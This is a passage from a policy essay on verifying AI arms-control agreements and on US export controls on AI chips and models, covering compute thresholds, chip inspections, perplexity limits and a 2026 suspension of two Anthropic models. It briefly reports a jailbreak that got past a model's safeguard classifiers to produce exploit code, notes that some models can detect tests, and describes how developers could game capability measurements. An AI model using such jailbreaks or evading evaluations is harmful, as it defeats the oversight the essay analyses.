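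10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips.

So a significant quantity would be about 32,500 H100s in the first year. After that, better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

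| Years later | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Days needed with 32,500 chips | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 | 90 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 10,800 | 30 | 15 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 | 10 | 5 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3 | 1.7 megawatts |

The tripling is a reasonable assumption. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That rate is slightly slower than the tripling and would leave about 4,100 chips after two years. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, which would leave between 1,200 and 9,900 chips. The prices that Roodman and Bye tracked fell much faster, but they also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. No single rate can be exactly right, because some of the most important improvements help more at one scale of training than at another.

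If a treaty exempted clusters of fewer than 30,000 chips, then after two years at the assumed rate some exempt clusters could carry out eight of the forbidden runs at once. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, concludes that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". Baker suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve. This is possible, but each reduction subjects more data centres and owners to inspection, including some owners who bought their chips when nobody planned to inspect them. The IAEA has never had to expand its inspections for a similar reason, since plutonium does not become more potent over time.

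The table also implies that a state could switch a data centre from serving customers to training a forbidden model with little more than a software change. Inspectors would have to notice during the training run, which could shrink from 90 days to ten. After the run, the state could copy the weights elsewhere, and taking the chips away would no longer deprive it of the model.

### From the chip factory to the office

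Researchers have proposed checks for each stage at which someone might cheat.

The first step would be a registry of advanced chips. The few companies that make them would record each chip's serial number, buyer and location, and owners would report every sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would use the registry as they use a state's declaration under a nuclear treaty, to know where the chips should be.

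Inspectors would then visit data centres, compare the chips with the registry and look for signs of tampering. Serial numbers would stop an owner from filling gaps with chips borrowed from another owner, as a state might borrow nuclear material. Owners may object to revealing where their data centres are, but Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even disclosed those of their nuclear bases. He estimates that inspections of large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

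Inspectors also need to check workloads, because a chip at its registered location can still be doing forbidden work. They could start with external signs such as power use and the traffic between chips. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, while answering customers' requests does not. This distinction has weakened because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

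A deeper check would use records from the chips themselves. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors pick some chips, read the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the developer's record really produces them. They would not have to examine many chips. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,600 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 82 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the forbidden run is

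1 − (1 − 0.036)^82 ≈ 95 per cent.

The hard part is making a record that the owner cannot forge and that does not reveal the owner's secrets. Baker thinks this is feasible but says someone must develop the technology before a treaty needs it.

Auditors inside AI companies would cover what inspectors cannot learn from chips, such as researchers' plans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor could similarly read code and research plans, attend meetings and talk to staff.

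In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider a different target, the AI inside weapons. States could limit features that outsiders can see, such as an autonomous weapon's size or payload, rather than its software. This might suit an agreement on drones, but it would not help with a general-purpose model, which has no outward features.

### Checking research as well as chips

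As long as algorithms keep improving, a cap on compute becomes weaker every year. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks whether a treaty could also limit the research behind those improvements. He has more reason than most to hope it could, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a draft agreement there to halt the development of superintelligence. He describes 28 possible measures and is frank about their weaknesses.

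The least technical measures are the closest to being ready. Governments could quickly set up channels for whistleblowers, perhaps with rewards and a promise of asylum for the whistleblower's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work would also need no new technology. Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way wouldn't need any either, but Scher thinks a competent cheat would get round those easily.

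For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the company's code and experiment logs and report only violations to inspectors, who would not see the rest. Someone would have to make sure that the system had access to all the code and that nobody could trick it. A similar system could read users' requests to a company's models and flag forbidden research. Many companies already scan requests for other kinds of misuse, so adding this check would be easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every chip would be much harder, and Scher lists chip-use checks in general among the measures that need a lot more development.

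He is also doubtful about testing models for unexplained improvements. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict how capable a model should be from what went into it, and some models can detect tests. A surprising score would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world. A small secret laboratory would still have trouble using its discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and if the laboratory tried to train a large model on a monitored cluster, inspectors could spot the unfamiliar method.

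Human researchers make secret projects easier to find. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and any of them might talk. But AI systems are taking over more of the work, and once they can do all of it, a secret project will need only chips. Whistleblowers, whom Scher ranks with intelligence gathering as the best means of finding secret projects, would then be much less useful. A treaty on research would therefore be easiest to verify now, but there is little sign that governments want one.

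Scher is unsure how well states could verify such restrictions. A limit on very large training runs looks much more practical than a ban on research, but without the ban, states would have to keep lowering the limit.

### Proof of compliance exposes secrets

Even a perfect set of checks might be unacceptable, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance usually sees other things as well. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement lasts only if cheating is a bad bet. If we leave out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the condition is

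[p + (1 − p) × d] × S ≥ p × G − k.

Here p is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheating side loses once the cheating comes to light. G is the gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that p is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 2. The right-hand side is then 4, and the left-hand side reaches 4 when d is one-third. With these numbers, the agreement needs monitoring that detects at least one in three of the secret efforts that have not yet succeeded.

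If spies and satellites can verify compliance, the states can make a deal without inspectors. If not, the state under suspicion has to let inspectors in, and what they learn might help an adversary attack it. Sometimes any access that would reveal enough to satisfy one side would be too dangerous for the other to allow.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it no longer had weapons to hide, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction convinced other governments that he was hiding something. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The great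 powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The conditions for a deal can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement.

### Where nuclear technology, cyber weapons and AI fall

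The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of weapon technology on two variables. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

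| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Is it deeply embedded? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Yes | No limits |
| AI | No | Increasingly | Vaynman and Volpe expect no limits |

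The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so IAEA inspectors have to go inside and take measurements. States tolerate these inspections because nuclear sites are fairly isolated from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not expect the inspectors to learn anything about West Germany's armed forces.

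Cyber weapons are hard for inspectors to verify. An intruder and a company testing its own defences may use the same code, and an inspector looking for weapons would need access to computers that also hold unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to end up in it. An inspector would have to look deep inside an AI system to learn its purpose, because the same system might be running a weapon, a bank or a hospital.

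Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the rockets that launched Soviet satellites looked like the ones that carried warheads. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, and American analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that could dock with another to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

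Inspectors need to tell military from civilian uses of AI only if the treaty treats them differently. If a treaty banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to recognise large runs but not determine what the models were for. States would then have to give up the civilian benefits of those models too.

### Whether superintelligence is an exception

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about superintelligence. They accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Since superintelligence does not exist yet, no economy or army depends on it. States could reveal even less to inspectors by keeping the training clusters away from the computers that run their military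 AI.

They also think that verification would not have to be very good. In their view, a race to superintelligence risks a war, a loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy in the winning state, so each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (Their table prints the last two the other way round, which contradicts their description of the game.) If q is the probability that the rival is complying, holding back pays when

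10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q),

which is true whenever q is at least one-ninth. On these numbers, a government that was only 11 per cent sure of its rival's compliance should still comply.

This result depends on the value of 2 given to winning the race alone. If a government thinks that value is 9, it needs to be 50 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If it thinks the value is more than 10, it will race however good the inspectors are, because verification can reassure a state that wants to comply but cannot make it want to. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to fear winning, but leaders who believe that their own engineers can keep control of a superintelligence will not share that fear.

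The claim that such a project would stand out also looks weaker than it did in 2024. The largest AI data centres belong to companies that use them both to train new models and to serve customers, and nothing visible distinguishes the next commercial model from a step towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to look inside some of the most valuable businesses in the world. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. At the rate of improvement in the table of chips, the second would happen soon. Their argument is strongest for a limit that begins soon and applies only to the largest training runs.

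### Measuring the model instead

By counting chips, inspectors measure what goes into a model. They could instead measure the model's capabilities, which would also reflect improvements in algorithms. But a lasting measure is hard to find because developers soon master most tests. Scher also notes that no test can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading developers agree on shared limits and measure them by perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the tester records the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log(probability)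 over the whole text. This average is lower for better predictors and would be zero for a perfect one.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores Pachocki published for OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models score below 0.8, where Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent, and a model at 0.8 gives it 45 per cent. Small differences in the score correspond to very large differences in ability, so a limit would have to be precise to a hundredth or so. Everyone would also have to use the same test text and divide it into pieces in the same way, or make an exact correction,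 because both affect the score.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in a broader proposal. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman worried that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match people's, if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

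Developers would have ways around a limit on perplexity. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer at the limit could do more reinforcement learning. A developer could also train a model to predict the test text slightly worse. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping the text secret and measuring the model before reinforcement learning begins, but they would then need access to the unfinished model, which is among the things a company guards most closely. They would also need another limit for the training that follows.

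Perplexity solves the problem of the moving threshold better than a chip count, because a model that reaches 0.76 with a tenth of the usual compute still scores 0.76. Measuring perplexity also reveals little about how the model was made, since an inspector needs only its predictions, not the algorithm or data behind them. But inspectors can measure only the models they know about, which is a great weakness in a treaty between states. To find out whether a state was training another model, inspectors would still need to know where the state's chips were and what they were being used for.

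## Export controls on chips, models and hacking tools

A government can restrict exports without its rival's consent or inspections of the rival's data centres. It needs power over its own companies and some agreement with the other countries that make the same products. Nuclear suppliers have restricted exports this way for half a century. The United States has tried it with AI chips since 2022, and tried it with two AI models for 18 days in June 2026.

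### The nuclear suppliers' club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and no treaty, inspectors or power to punish. Its members agree on two lists of goods, and each applies them through its own licensing law. The trigger list covers things made for nuclear use, such as reactors, centrifuges and plants that extract plutonium. Since 1992 a member may normally sell these to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, not just material connected with the purchase. The other list covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength steel. The members added it after they learned how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme.

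Members also tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and they have agreed not to make the same sale without consulting the member that refused. Otherwise a refusal would pass the business to a competitor.

The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. This reassures members but makes the rules hard to apply evenly. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 condition, although India had never accepted safeguards on all its facilities. China joined in 2004 and kept building reactors for Pakistan, saying that an older agreement covered them. It has since blocked India's application to join.

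Suppliers outside the club have damaged the controls more than disputes among its members have. A.Q. Khan's network evaded the controls by ordering centrifuge parts from workshops in several countries, where each order looked like ordinary engineering work. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying thousands of such parts from Malaysia, where they were made, to Libya. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and parts from the network in 1987 and first enriched uranium at Natanz in 2006. By then it could make most of the centrifuge itself, and suppliers could withhold only some special materials and components. The club had probably delayed Iran's programme by years, but it could no longer stop it.

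### How the chip controls grew

AI chips have no equivalent group. The United States has usually acted first and pressed other countries in the supply chain to follow, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 with controls on chipmaking machines. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools or designs, so the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs an American license for some of its sales.

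The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. Its first large package, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip fell under the 2022 controls only if it computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that computed just as fast but had slower connections. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. After some confusion about whether the license requirement still applied, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

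BIS next targeted the equipment and parts that China would need to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

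The Biden administration's last and broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

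Policy towards China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now considers such sales case by case, subject to conditions. For example, Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to US customers.

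If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to sell half as many, 500,000, to China. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would take about the 32,500 chips calculated earlier, and 500,000 would be enough for 15 such runs at once.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the controlled chips they were barred from buying. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and let engineers in Beijing train models on them.

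On 15 November BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. The text itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works mainly through the sale of the chips. Together with the earlier rules, it means that an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to:

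- China, Macau and several dozen other countries, and any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports;
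- any data centre, wherever it is, that the exporter knows will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries.

A data centre that starts serving such companies after it has received its chips also needs a license. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The exemption for American companies in the five named countries covers only the license for sending chips there, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may not rent them to a Chinese developer without a license. Because the controls apply to chips sent or transferred abroad, they do not seem to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

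Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s.

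A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 760 H100s. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years from now, training an equally capable model on the same chips would take about 14 months. The limit is therefore strict today but will become less so if BIS does not change it.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operators have linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and use them to run small experiments at each site or to serve customers. It could not easily train one large model across the sites, because linking them would bring them under the rule.

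The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have a say in the rules they enforce, whereas Malaysia and Singapore have to enforce, or at least not obstruct, rules that the United States wrote.

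### Smuggling

A smuggler typically sets up a company in a country that needs no license, orders servers from a distributor and sends them on through another port under a false description. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. The range is wide because nobody keeps a chip registry that would narrow it.

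The numbers from court cases are firmer but smaller. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, the group set out dummy servers for auditors to count. IAEA inspectors look for the same trick with nuclear fuel assemblies.

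The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of which may have led to chips reaching China. Some of the business may have been legal, since a Singapore company could rent out chips to Chinese customers before the November rule.

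Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC, the world's most advanced chipmaker. In 2024 the analysis company TechInsights found a piece of TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC cut off the Chinese designer that had ordered it. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces, enough for about a million of Huawei's two-piece processors. If they were right, Huawei got more processors through this one deception than the median estimate of the number smuggled in a year, though each was slower than an H100. This is why the November rule puts so much of the burden on factories.

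### Chinese substitutes

China can also make its own chips, but not yet enough. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has to repeat steps on older ones, which slows production and wastes more silicon. The supply of memory also limits production. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into repeated faults and gone back to Nvidia's. The Huawei data centre that Epoch AI measured in November 2026 had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, which suggests that output has grown but the gap is still wide.

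Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed because they had spurred on Chinese rivals and deprived American companies of their market in China. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, but the effect he described is real, because a Chinese chipmaker with a captive home market earns the money and experience it needs to improve. However, China began subsidising its chip industry on a large scale in 2014, eight years before the first controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, while the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory kept those chips scarce.

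Export controls on chips still work better than nuclear export controls did against Iran once it could make centrifuges, but the chip controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the AI frontier.

### An order against two models

Unlike chips, which have to cross a border, a model can stay on its owner's servers while people all over the world use it. In June 2026 the US government tried for the first time to restrict this remote use.

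According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to phrase requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

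At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Better identity checks at login would not have solved the problem. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically on behalf of staff in several countries.

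On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

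### What the law allowed

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular product. Such letters are attractive, according to Lawfare, because the requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a regulation needs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had sent one to Nvidia in 2025, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes them as increasingly common.

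According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation on exports for military intelligence. The department could apply the controls to foreigners inside the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

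According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the second provision is an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for published software. That argument looks weak because Anthropic had offered the public access to Fable 5 but not a copy of it.

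The department's own past advice supplied a better objection. Wiley notes that BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no controlled technology. Fable 5's users received answers, and the weights never left Anthropic's control. The department could reply that some answers are controlled technology, but it would then have to say which ones. The controls ended before a court had to decide the question.

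### Why the controls ended

The administration's reasons are known mostly at second hand. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared a jailbreak would put dangerous hacking skills in the wrong hands, and that the Amazon report convinced them this was about to happen. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic does think the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

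Both sides said the controls ended because the safeguards had improved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the new classifier changed little. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 had written. Anthropic also reports that government researchers found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they were right, Fable 5 was about as safe on 12 June as on 30 June.

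Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This explanation fits Fable 5 well but Mythos 5 less well. Anthropic says no other model was as good as Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, yet Mythos 5 was the first to return, though only to selected American users.

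Politics may also have played a part. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* accuses the administration of applying export controls selectively to a firm it disliked. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

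The most likely explanation combines these. The case against Fable 5 was weak once officials could compare it with other models, and a shutdown hurt American customers as well as foreign ones. The new classifier and the promises of early access were concessions the government could point to when it lifted the order. No public evidence proves that officials reasoned this way.

CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, complained on LinkedIn of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the agency that stopped Fable and Mythos was also allowing exports of high-end AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

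The episode showed that the owner of a closed model can cut off every user within hours, whereas a country that has sold a reactor cannot take it back.

### Admitting trusted users

Developers had already begun limiting their most dangerous models to users they chose, rather than restricting them by nationality. Defenders got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 for organisations that maintain important software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and Anthropic soon admitted several dozen others.

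OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, admits many more people. Individuals prove their identity, and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. Those who pass can ask for help with security work that the ordinary model would refuse, and users who accept closer checks can get more permissive models.

Both programmes resemble the nuclear suppliers' condition of supply, since customers accept some oversight in return for the technology. Anthropic's general release of Fable 5 did this to a lesser extent, because the company kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. An American license based on nationality would have excluded a German hospital's security team and admitted an American criminal, whereas a check on identity and purpose at least addresses the risk of misuse.

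Nuclear suppliers have promised not to undercut one another, but the AI companies have made no equivalent promise. Someone whom Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, and neither company has to explain a refusal. The companies also tend to choose large American firms that are already partners or customers, which leaves most foreign governments waiting for access. A defender admitted to the programme can still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

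It is also unclear how voluntary such arrangements still are. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which developers could let the government examine models before release. R Street describes the letter sent to Anthropic ten days later as the kind of compulsory approval that the order said it did not create. Mayer Brown quotes one company as saying that, at the government's request, it released models first to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. HSF Kramer questions whether a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic can really decline.

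### Weights that anyone can download

All these measures depend on the developer keeping the weights private. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Within hours of publication, copies may exist in dozens of countries. A government can order the developer to take down the original, but it cannot find all the copies.

American export rules do not restrict the publication of open-weight models. They generally exempt published software, and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights applied only to closed models. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the United States now has no standing entry for model weights on its export control list. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and only Beijing could stop their publication.

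Governments still have some ways to limit the spread of AI models. They can require tests before a developer in their own country publishes a model, and they can make developers protect closed weights better against theft. They can ask the few large websites that host models to remove one, which would deter casual users but not a determined group. They can also restrict access to the chips needed to run a model at scale.

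In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also face challenges under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to orders that prevent publication. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, and two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued for the right to publish theirs. Appeals courts held in both cases that the First Amendment protects source code, though the court in Bernstein's case later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, by which time the government was relaxing its rules.

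American courts have not settled how much protection model weights get as speech, but it may be less than source code gets. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, while nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, and most people download weights to use them. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, and a ban would prevent that. In 2001, a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but allowed a restriction aimed at what the program did. A court might treat weights the same way. On that reasoning, a ban on publishing models shown to be able to carry out serious attacks would be more likely to survive than a ban on all models above a certain size.

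### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments had tried to control a purely digital weapon before, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Founded in 1996, it is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it decides by consensus and leaves licensing to its members. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not.

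In 2011 protesters and journalists found evidence that Arab governments had bought European spyware to watch dissidents. Britain and France proposed controls, and in December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their export control list. They defined this roughly as software that evades or defeats a device's protections and either takes data, changes it, or makes the device run an outsider's instructions.

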